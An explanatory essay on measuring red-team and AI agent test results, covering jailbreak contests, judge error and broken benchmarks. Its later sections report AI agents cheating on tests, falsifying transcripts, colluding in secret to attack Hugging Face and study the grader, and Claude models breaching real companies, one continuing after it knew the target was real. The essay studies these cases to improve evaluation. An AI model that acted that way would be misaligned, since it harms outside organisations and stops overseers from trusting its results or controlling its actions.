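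A test can also make a system look safer than it is. The AI company Anthropic developed filters that screen the inputs and outputs of its model Claude. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company first invited outside testers to attack a prototype for two months. The prototype held up well, but it refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power to be practical. Anthropic then built a lighter version and tested it with 10,000 automatically generated attacks. The human testers' results are evidence about the prototype and can't simply be applied to its replacement. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced another version that uses less computing power and refuses fewer requests, and that version needs its own evidence.

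To check the report about the stranger's address, the retailer should compare the test copy with the live assistant on the items it logs for any exercise, such as the model version and tool permissions. It should also compare the filter settings, the limit on requests per account, and the settings for the randomness and length of answers. If the test copy could read every order but the live assistant can read only those of the logged-in customer, the report describes a fault in the test copy.

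### Repeating the attempt

Participants at DEF CON in 2024 had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs, as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explains in *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024). Reports were most often rejected because they gave a single instance of an already known kind of failure. In *GRT2 Review*, a participant named Farley describes improving a report by adding nine examples, the percentage of wrong answers and the passage in the documentation that he was disputing.

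Percentages make selective reporting easy, because a tester can show ten failures and leave out 200 harmless answers. The event's software prevented this by recording every prompt and output. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments did not match their data.

The retailer's reviewers repeat the tester's attempt 20 times, each in a fresh session, and the assistant reveals a stranger's address in six of them. The estimated success rate is 30 per cent, with a Wilson interval of about 15 to 52 per cent. The reviewers exclude the original success from this estimate because they would not have investigated the attempt if it had failed. If none of the 20 repeats had worked, the original leak would still have happened, and the true rate could still have been as high as 14 per cent.

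A low success rate per attempt may offer little reassurance, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

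The word "independently" matters because two assistants with the same average failure rate can differ in how much an attacker gains from repetition. Suppose each is tested with 100 different requests and fails in 1 per cent of single attempts. With the first assistant, every request has a 1 per cent chance of working on each attempt, so an attacker who tries each one 100 times will succeed with about 63 of them. With the second, one request always works and the other 99 never do, so repetition gains nothing. Evaluators can distinguish the two by repeating each request, but not from the average of a single round of attempts.

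The definition of an attempt also matters. Conversations at DEF CON in 2023 averaged about ten turns, and AI Village says that participants in long conversations can keep adjusting their approach until something works. It recommends limiting the number of turns in easier or more objective challenges. The retailer could count turns, conversations or testers, as long as it says which and uses the same unit in every report.

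### What an attack success rate estimates

Organisations often summarise a red-team exercise with an attack success rate. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that such a rate describes only one session and may not be reproducible, and they suggest averaging over repeated runs. Averaging helps with chance variation, but Chouldechova and colleagues are more concerned with rates that measure different things.

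They compare the problem to a medical trial. If 65 per cent of patients on a new drug survive for three years and 40 per cent of those on the old one do, doctors care about the difference because it suggests what would happen to other patients. The observed percentages are estimates of unknown probabilities in a wider population. An attack success rate is likewise an estimate of the probability that an attack of a certain kind would succeed. That probability has a definite meaning only when the researchers have specified several things:

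- the goals that attackers might pursue, and how common each goal is
- the criterion for success
- the conditions, such as what attackers know and how many tries they get
- the rule for combining several attempts at one goal into a single result

The last item is easy to miss because the name is misleading. Most published rates give the share of goals that attackers achieved, not the share of individual attempts that worked. Researchers can therefore raise the rate by allowing more attempts at each goal.

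Chouldechova and colleagues found an example in a study that reported success rates of 89 per cent for one attack on Meta's Llama 2 model and 31 per cent for another. For the first attack, the original researchers generated 392 answers to each request, used software to pick the most promising one, and counted a success if the judge accepted it. For the second, they generated one final answer. With 392 tries, even a request with a 1 per cent chance of success per answer would produce at least one success 98 per cent of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. The first attack may still be better, but that can't be determined from these figures.

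To see how much the extra tries contributed, they reran part of the study with 100 requests and 49 different settings for how the model chooses its words. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20 per cent under nearly all the settings, but the share of requests that worked at least once in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random. The added randomness made some requests less likely to work, but it raised others from almost no chance to a small one, and many of those succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

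They then tested whether elaborate attacks work better than repeating a request. Repeating each unmodified request up to 50 times succeeded for 83 per cent of requests on one Llama 2 model. An earlier study had reported 88 per cent, give or take four points, for the best of 17 attacks on the same model, and below 60 per cent for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so their figures aren't strictly comparable. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and newer models may give quite different percentages, but repeating a request gives any model whose answers vary more chances to comply.

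The paper recommends that researchers comparing rates define exactly what they are measuring, make sure that the quantities on both sides are alike, and check that complying with each test request really would be harmful. It also recommends reporting how accurate the judge is for each system and each kind of attack, and correcting the rates if its errors differ between them. Researchers also need detailed logs, because Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments when the existing records were too coarse to reanalyse.

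The paper exempts from these demands exercises that only look for examples of bad behaviour, including kinds nobody had thought of. Such an example is an "existence proof" and needs no percentage. The retailer can fix the leak of strangers' addresses without knowing whether the rate is 15 or 52 per cent. It needs a well-defined rate only to claim that the assistant is safer than last year's or a competitor's.

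The 2023 DEF CON figures show how easily a collection of examples can be mistaken for a measurement. Participants submitted 6,384 of 17,469 conversations, and graders accepted 2,702. That is 42.3 per cent of submissions (the organisers' slides give 45.39 per cent without explaining the difference) and 15.5 per cent of all conversations. Neither figure is the probability that an attack succeeds, because participants chose what to submit and could keep trying until they had something worth submitting.

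### Judging the outputs

The tester who reports a leak shouldn't decide whether it counts, particularly if she earns a bonus for each success. A trial event at Howard University in July 2023 produced about 10,000 model outputs in an hour and a few hundred submissions. The organiser could not grade several submissions because he lacked the cultural background. AI Village concluded that one person could do the initial sorting, but that final grades needed more than one grader. The retailer can measure agreement between its graders with kappa, as it would for evaluators in an incident-response exercise.

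At the 2024 event, the judges reviewed every report by hand and consulted lawyers and other specialists. They found that whether an answer was harmful sometimes depended on why the user wanted it, and that the automated scoring tools supplied to participants caused more confusion than benefit. McGregor and colleagues thought the most useful addition would be a way for participants to label each output themselves, for example as safe or unsafe, so that judges could check the labels against the text.

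People can't read 100,000 outputs, so large exercises use another language model as the judge. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude protected by filters. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The automated judge compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards and passed the answer if the two shared enough detail.

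This judge mistakenly refused to grade about 1 per cent of submissions, including 10 per cent of those for the fourth question. Most of the participants affected simply submitted again. Anthropic corrected these errors in its analysis and regraded the work of two people who had passed seven questions but not the eighth. Anthropic calculated that rerunning the judge would have changed 0.26 per cent of all results. This suggests the refusals had little effect, but it doesn't measure how often the judge's decisions were wrong, because a judge that consistently accepts harmless answers will accept them again on a rerun.

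Participants can also learn to game the grading. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* quotes the company's researchers as saying that many participants in its earlier two-month test did better by exploiting the marking scheme than by defeating the filters. Long answers, for instance, could gain marks through their volume of technical detail. A reviewer who reads a sample of high-scoring answers should notice this quickly.

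Even a fairly accurate judge can mislead badly when real successes are rare. Suppose an automated judge has a sensitivity of 90 per cent, meaning that it flags 90 per cent of real successes, and a specificity of 95 per cent, meaning that it correctly passes over 95 per cent of harmless outputs. It flags 80 of 1,000 attempts on the retailer's assistant. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula that relates the flags to the true success rate, which in these terms is:

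Flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

True rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or about 3.5 per cent, less than half the 8 per cent the judge reported.

| | Judge flags | Judge doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 32 | 3 | 35 |
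| No success | 48 | 917 | 965 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

About 48 of the 80 flags are false. The correction is fragile because it depends on an estimate of the judge's accuracy from examples that people have graded. If the retailer tested the judge on 200 harmless outputs and it got 190 right, its specificity could plausibly be from 91 to 97 per cent. At 91 per cent, false flags alone would account for all 80 and the true rate could be zero, while at 97 per cent the true rate would be about 6 per cent.

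The retailer should have people read all 80 flagged outputs, since there are so few. That removes the false flags but doesn't find the three or so successes the judge missed. Reading 100 of the 920 unflagged outputs would probably turn up none of these, so finding none would not show that the judge caught every success.

Comparisons between systems are even more vulnerable to a judge's errors. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge correctly classifies 80 per cent of each system's outputs. The measured failure rates are 46 and 60 per cent because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. They also cite a published attack that succeeded 24 per cent of the time against Claude Haiku and 40 per cent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet when fixed rules determined what counted as a success. With ChatGPT as the judge,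 the rates were 64 and 36 per cent, which made Haiku appear to be the less safe model.

### Duplicates and harm

The retailer's reviewers can now sort the 14 reports. In three, the assistant had invented the addresses. Two more describe attacks that worked only because the test copy had wider access than the live assistant. The other nine remain, but several may describe the same weakness in different words.

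A practical rule is to treat two reports as duplicates if one repair would fix both problems. An engineer should make this decision, because similar transcripts can have different causes and very different ones can depend on the same missing access check. After the repair, the reviewers can confirm the decision by checking whether both problems are fixed.

Paying for each report makes duplicates more likely. McGregor and colleagues say the $50 prizes brought in a large number of jailbreaks that participants could mass-produce. They suggest a public board of accepted reports, which would show newcomers what a good report looks like and save judges from repeatedly explaining that a flaw had already been found. Duplicates are still informative, because if several testers find the same weakness independently, an attacker will probably find it too.

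The nine reports turn out to describe three weaknesses.

| Weakness | Reports | Successes when repeated | What each success exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 of 20 | One stranger's address |
| B | 1 | 3 of 300 | The details of 400 orders |
| C | 2 | 18 of 20 | One stranger's first name |

C has the highest success rate and B the lowest, but B ranks first by the expected number of orders or addresses exposed per attempt, with 4 (1 per cent of 400) against 0.3 for A. An attacker who tries B 100 times has about a 63 per cent chance of getting the details of 400 orders. The retailer should fix B first, even though only one tester found it and it rarely works.

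Expected numbers are a crude guide, since one leaked address could endanger somebody hiding from a violent partner. The rating should also reflect how much the test helped the attacker. In ordinary service, Anthropic could watch for users who repeatedly set off the filters and update the filters when it found a weakness, but it kept them unchanged throughout the public test. It also points out that its automated judge showed participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try following the instructions to find out. But the retailer's testers could see for themselves when they had a stranger's address, so a real attacker would know nearly as much as they did.

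### Retesting after the fix

The reviewers should first repeat the original attempts under the original conditions. The number of attempts they need depends on how often the attack worked before the fix. If weakness A still worked 30 per cent of the time, 20 attempts in a row would fail in less than one in a thousand retests. Even if its true rate had been only 15 per cent and had not changed, this would happen in about 4 per cent of retests. Twenty failures in a row are therefore good evidence that the fix for A has had an effect. They would be almost worthless as evidence for weakness B, because an attack with a 1 per cent success rate fails 20 times in a row 82 per cent of the time. The retailer would need about 300 failures in a row for similar confidence in the fix for B.

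A repair can also block only the exact wording in the report, much as a team can pass a repeated exercise from memory. Someone who hasn't seen the repair should therefore write variations on the original attempt. If those succeed, the weakness is still open, even if the original wording no longer works.

The retailer also needs to check that the assistant still does its job, because an assistant that refuses every question about deliveries would pass the retest. Anthropic compared refusals with and without its lighter filters on a random sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 per cent with the filters, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size.

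A change in the judge's accuracy can look like an improvement in the assistant. Suppose the fix makes the assistant's answers shorter and plainer but leaves the true success rate of attacks at 3.5 per cent. If the judge then makes fewer mistakes on harmless answers, so that its specificity rises from 95 to 98 per cent, the share of attempts it flags will drop from 8 to about 5 per cent. The measured attack success rate would fall by more than a third, although the assistant is no safer. The reviewers should check the judge against human grades both before and after the fix.

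### When the red team finds nothing

Suppose the testers make 300 independent attempts at another kind of attack and none succeeds. The true success rate is probably not zero. If it were 1 per cent, 300 failures in a row would happen about 5 per cent of the time, so the upper limit at the 95 per cent confidence level is about 1 per cent. When there are many attempts, this limit is roughly 3 divided by their number, so getting it down to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 attempts without a success.

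An attacker would probably break a system at the 1 per cent limit within 100 tries, so the limit is less reassuring than it sounds. It also depends on the attempts being independent. If the testers used 30 requests ten times each, and each request either always works or never does, the tests count as only 30 attempts, and the upper limit is nearly 10 per cent.

The calculation applies only to attacks like the ones the testers tried. Repeating those attacks, however many times, won't extend it to methods that none of the testers thought of. Automated attackers, including AI agents, can easily make thousands of attempts, but thousands of attempts with one unpromising method may be less informative than an afternoon's work by a talented tester.

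Anthropic's tests illustrate how more time and more people can turn up a jailbreak after none has been found. In the two-month test of the prototype, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, which had to work on all ten forbidden questions. The reward was up to $15,000, but nobody found one. In the public test of February 2025, nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two.

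The company then checked those four successes against its contest guidelines. It confirmed one universal jailbreak and judged another borderline because the participant had fed in parts of the answer. The other two participants had detailed answers to all eight questions, but their methods did not meet the definition of universal. The public test therefore produced one success or four, depending on how success is defined.

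The public result doesn't show that the protection had become weaker since the two-month test. The questions, rules and feedback were different, and more people took part. Even if the tests had been identical, zero successes among 183 participants would fit well with one success among the 339 people Anthropic counted in the public test. If one participant in 339 could succeed, a group of 183 would have a 58 per cent chance of containing nobody who could. Anthropic also counted only people who had passed at least one question, out of nearly 14,000 who tried the test, so the success rate per participant depends heavily on who is counted.

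A weak red team can make any system look strong. One check is to run the same attacks on a version without the protection. Anthropic's 10,000 automated attacks succeeded 86 per cent of the time against Claude without the filters and 4.4 per cent of the time with them. If they had also failed against the unprotected model, the low rate with filters would not have shown that the filters worked. The comparison shows that these attacks could succeed, but not that they resembled the ones a determined person would invent.

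The retailer can test its testers by planting a few weaknesses in the copy of the assistant that they attack. If the testers find only two out of five, they are probably missing many others of similar difficulty, and a clean report from them on any other part of the assistant deserves little weight. Finding all five would be more encouraging, as long as the planted weaknesses weren't easy to find.

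## When the participant is an AI agent

An AI agent is a model that works through a task on its own, such as by searching logs, running commands or writing code. The retailer might test one before letting it handle security alerts, and AI developers often test agents to learn what their newest models can do. The five causes of a poor result still apply, but an agent can also pass undeservedly by finding a copy of the answer or exploiting the grader. It can do this in thousands of runs that nobody watches.

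A badly built test can also harm outsiders. If staff tell an agent to break into a simulated company and mistakenly leave the test connected to the internet, the agent may break into a real one. Human participants can phone a controller if they notice something odd, but an agent often has nobody to contact. When it faces an impossible task, it can then only give up or try something the staff didn't intend.

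Evaluators can often read the reasoning an AI agent writes while it works, an advantage they lack with human participants. This text is usually their evidence when they say that a model "recognised" something, but it may be incomplete or misleading, just as a human participant's own account may be.

### Tasks that nobody could pass

The best figures on broken tasks come from programming benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that AI developers have widely used to compare models. Each problem comes from a real bug reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source projects (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). The agent gets the bug report, which corresponds to the cue in an exercise, along with the code from before the fix. It then writes its own fix and passes if the code passes a set of hidden tests, which serve as the answer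 key.

OpenAI had already tried to remove bad problems in 2024, when three engineers checked each of 1,699 candidates to select the final 500. By February 2026 the best score had reached 80.9 per cent and was rising slowly, so OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the problems. It examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. At least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 per cent) had serious faults.

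| Fault | Share of the 138 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests demand a detail that the problem doesn't mention | 35.5% | The tests look for a function with one particular name |
| The tests check for extra repairs that the problem doesn't mention | 18.8% | The original change fixed three faults, and the problem describes one |
| Other faults | 5.1% | – |

A test that requires a particular function name is a grading fault, like the retailer's answer key that accepted only one way to stop the emails. Testing for repairs that the problem description doesn't mention is closer to a scenario fault, because the agent had no cue to make them.

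The 59.4 per cent applies only to these 138 problems. OpenAI chose them because o3 kept failing them, and even a good model will keep failing a problem if its tests are unfair. If the other 362 were all sound, the rate for the whole set would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4 per cent. The true figure is probably higher, because the audit didn't cover the problems that o3 solved reliably, and some of those may have tests that accept bad answers.

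Even 16.4 per cent is enough to distort comparisons between the best models. A model that solved every sound problem and failed every faulty one would score 83.6 per cent, less than three points above the best score at the time. To score much higher, a model has to pass unfair tests, which is easier if it has seen the answers. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 problems it considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new setting that the problem didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it knew about the setting from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. An agent that has read the answers in training has an advantage similar to that of a team that has rehearsed the graded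 scenario, but the organisers may never discover the agent's advantage.

The original programmer's fix passes the tests, but that doesn't show that the problem is fair, because programmers wrote the tests to check that fix. As with a human exercise, a proper trial run needs an engineer who has seen only what the agent will see.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder set, SWE-bench Pro. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had screened the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 for closer review. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 tasks broken (27.4 per cent of the full set), while software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken.

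This estimate is for the whole set, but it leaves out any broken tasks that the filter missed. If 5 per cent of the 445 unflagged tasks were also broken, the estimate would rise by 22 tasks, or three percentage points. Reviewers could estimate how many the filter missed by checking a random sample of the unflagged tasks.

Models must also have passed some of the broken tasks. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only sound tasks would score at most 70 per cent. The other ten points must come from broken tasks, so the best model passed at least a third of them. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the whole set, and the agent-assisted reviewers in 4.1 per cent. In other cases the model may have guessed the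 missing detail or copied the answer. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

OpenAI builds some of the models that these tests rank, so it has a stake in the audits. They would be more reassuring if an outsider had repeated them. But the examples it published from SWE-bench Verified are easy to check without trusting OpenAI, since a problem can't fairly require a function name it never mentions.

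### One set of runs, three scores

When an agent cheats, evaluators have to decide how to count the run. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this decision in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was measuring the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. The test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

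METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
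|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three use the same runs. An invented example helps explain the gap. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four cheats. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheats count as failures, 50 per cent if evaluators discard them (three out of six) and 70 per cent if they count as successes. Suppose also that the success rate falls by ten points each time the tasks double in length. If the 40-point gap between the strictest and most generous rules is the same at every length, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time is four doublings, or 16 times, longer under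 the most generous rule than under the strictest.

The strict and generous rules work like the worst and best cases for the retailer's team. Discarding runs in which the agent cheated is equivalent to the exclusion rules for human teams, but it's a poor choice here. A scenario writer's missing attachment is unrelated to the team's skill, whereas an agent's cheating may well depend on how hard the task is, so the remaining runs are not a fair sample. METR lost all its data on several of the most informative long tasks by discarding such runs, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

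The 11.3 hours isn't a safe minimum either. The true figure is lower if METR missed some of the cheating, because those runs counted as honest successes, and higher if Sol could have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on. The rate of cheating may also depend on the wording of the instructions, according to METR, so a different prompt could have given the same model a different score.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, and relied for this on other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend. An indeterminate exercise can be compatible with a fairly confident judgement, as long as the judgement rests on something else. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR reports making no changes to its conclusions as a result.)

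A company choosing an agent can reasonably count cheats as failures, because a cheat leaves the actual work undone. But the company should also report the rate of cheating separately, because an agent that fails 20 per cent of its tasks and reports every failure is much safer than one that fails as many and hides half of its failures.

### Attacks on real companies during Anthropic's tests

In several security tests in 2026, agents attacked organisations that had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three cases. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a version of Claude reached the internet and then gained unauthorised access to real systems.

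All three cases were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a participant has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The environment belonged to a testing company called Irregular and was supposed to have no internet connection. Because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic, it was connected, and neither company noticed. In its instructions, Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where it could look for the text. Anthropic had also switched off its usual safeguards against misuse.

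The three models behaved differently.

- Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company, but a real company's website had the same name. In four runs the model attacked the real one, taking passwords and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised in every run that the system was real, and it never stopped for that reason. In two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
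- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public site, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to go further into that company's systems. Early on, the model had written that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then talked itself out of the worry, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that somebody had staged the scene.
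- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later it worked out that the target had no connection to the exercise, concluded that it was real and stopped.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that its designers believed the fictional name belonged to nobody, and attributes the match to a human oversight. Anyone could have caught this scenario fault by looking the name up.

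In August, Anthropic discovered a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had reached outside systems in January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A first scan of the 481 million transcripts selected 9.2 million for Claude to read in a second scan. Anthropic reports that the second scan found the four known cases again and nothing else as bad. This is some evidence that the method works, but it can't rule out a case that both stages would miss.

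Meta also disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during a test by Irregular. According to ComplexDiscovery, an Irregular spokesperson attributed this to the same environment problem that Anthropic had described. OpenAI reported a separate incident in another of Irregular's tests. The Record notes that all three developers blamed some form of misconfiguration, and that Irregular has not said how many incidents occurred in total. If one fault in a shared environment can affect several developers, each should ask the supplier for that total before its next test.

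### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's own incident in July was larger. OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that ask an agent to exploit a known weakness in a piece of software. The environment was supposed to keep agents away from the internet and from each other. They could install software only through a dedicated internal service, and their instructions allowed them to use only the weakness named in each task.

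The service did not keep the agents apart, and it had a flaw nobody knew about. Some agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another, and others reached the internet. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days.

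Broken tasks played a large part in this. OpenAI says in its August report that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, and that 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among these. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some of the 198 may only be very hard, but ExploitGym itself estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Agents given such targets had no honest way to pass and enough computing budget to keep trying for days, and many looked for ways to cheat.

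They also misunderstood how OpenAI would grade them. Within hours, some agents had found a way to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. They thought this wouldn't be enough because they expected a grader to read the record of each run and check the method. OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, so according to METR the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks. If they had, the evaluation would have recorded a success, and OpenAI might have learned about the grading fault much later.

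OpenAI and METR describe the agents' motive differently. OpenAI's report emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions online. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, since many were already convinced that their tasks had no solution. Both accounts describe cheating, but they suggest different fixes, because hiding the solutions better would do little to discourage an agent that wants to study the grader.

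The exercise staff were first warned on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were passing messages, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline, found that agents had gained administrator access, made repairs and resumed security tests on 7 July. The new messages began the next day. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. In a human exercise, letting play continue after the first warning would count as a control fault.

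METR's evidence has some unusual weaknesses because it relied on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. About 5 per cent of the agents under investigation were also Sol. METR found that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that Sol had misled METR. Using the same model as participant and evaluator is a worse conflict of interest than a consultant grading a client. METR had little choice in the time available, but an investigator with more time could have a different company's model read a sample of the same transcripts.

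METR also found at least 96 transcripts that agents had partly falsified, apparently as small tests. OpenAI says in its report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two organisations may mean different logs or different attempts. Either way, this is another reason to keep logs where participants can't alter them.

### Separate verdicts on the environment and the agent

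Anthropic judged its July incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (their tendency to act as their developers intend). There is a good case for this, because the people running the test had told the models something false, and the models had an instruction to attack. CISA's tabletop template similarly asks human players to accept implausible features of a scenario and carry on. Security exercises would be impossible if every participant treated every realistic detail as a possible real emergency.

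But that defence covers only what a participant does while the false belief is reasonable. Opus 4.7 kept attacking after it had recognised that the company was real. A human tester who did the same could hardly blame the briefing. Reviewers should therefore record both the environment fault that put the model in that position and the model's conduct in continuing the attack.

The counterfactual test used for human teams gives the same answer. If the environment had been properly sealed, no real company would have been harmed, so the set-up was a cause. If the agent had stopped at the first good evidence, the damage would have been smaller, so its conduct was also a cause. Sealing the environment would only have hidden the agent's tendency to carry on, which might then have appeared for the first time at a customer's site.

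| Agent | Verdict on the set-up | Verdict on the agent's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Fault: open internet, a real company's name and no stated limits | Error: it continued after recognising a real target |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Fault: open internet and no stated limits | Error, partly excused by the false briefing: it raised the right concern and dismissed it on weak evidence |
| Anthropic's research model | Fault: open internet and no stated limits | Mixed: it stopped without prompting, but only after breaking in |
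| Meta's model | Fault: the same environment problem | Depends on its instructions and on whether it recognised a real target |
| OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack | Fault: impossible tasks, a flawed shared service and unheeded warnings | Error: they broke an explicit rule and recognised that the attack was out of scope |

These verdicts are judgements, and the one on Mythos 5 is the most debatable. Anthropic thinks the lengths the model went to were less than ideal, whatever it believed. A model can be at fault for a sincere mistake if the mistake was careless, and this one was careless given the stakes. If the model was wrong about being in a simulation, strangers would run harmful software, whereas wrongly assuming it was on the internet would only lose it some points.

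Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given it access. This makes it harder to attribute everything Mythos 5 did in the July cases to the misconfiguration that accidentally connected it to the internet, though the two tests differed in other ways.

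Anthropic's three cases don't establish that newer models behave better. The most recent model did stop, and Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with improvement but that more tests would be needed. The scenarios were all different, and the newest model's good behaviour comes from a single run.

Training, the remedy for a human team's errors, may have caused an AI agent's error. OpenAI found that the research model had sometimes earned rewards in training for getting around its restrictions, and that this behaviour became more common as training went on. A company that buys an agent can't retrain it as its developer could, but it can restrict what the agent can access, add supervision or choose another model.

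A verdict on an agent's conduct in a test may also not apply to the product that customers use. After the incident, OpenAI built a new test and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in its public ChatGPT service. This is OpenAI's own figure, from one kind of test. A buyer should test the agent with the settings it will have in use, as a red team should check that it is attacking the live version.

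### Designing a test that supports both verdicts

If the retailer wants to test an agent that will investigate alerts and shut off compromised accounts, the incidents suggest some precautions, though nobody has tested them together.

Before the test, an engineer who didn't build the environment should try to reach the internet and the retailer's live systems from inside it. Someone should also check every invented company name and web address against real ones. The instructions should list the systems the agent may touch, and tell it to stop and report if it finds anything else. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. It would also make the agent's conduct much easier to judge, because without one, an agent that goes out of scope may only have misread the task rather than broken a rule.

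The agent also needs a way to say honestly that a task is broken. The retailer could let it answer "this can't be done with the access I have" and give full marks when that is true. The retailer could test whether the agent uses this answer properly by including a few tasks it knows are impossible and checking that the agent doesn't also give up on the possible ones.

During the test, someone with the authority to stop it should watch for connections that shouldn't exist. Afterwards, the reviewers should read a sample of passes as well as failures, and record their verdict on the environment before assessing the agent. If 40 of 50 alerts were sound, and the agent handled 34 of them honestly, cheated on two and failed four, the retailer should report 34 out of 40 (85 per cent) with two cheats, and list the ten broken alerts as its own mistakes. It should also report any cheating on those ten,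 because the agent will encounter broken tools and missing data in real work.
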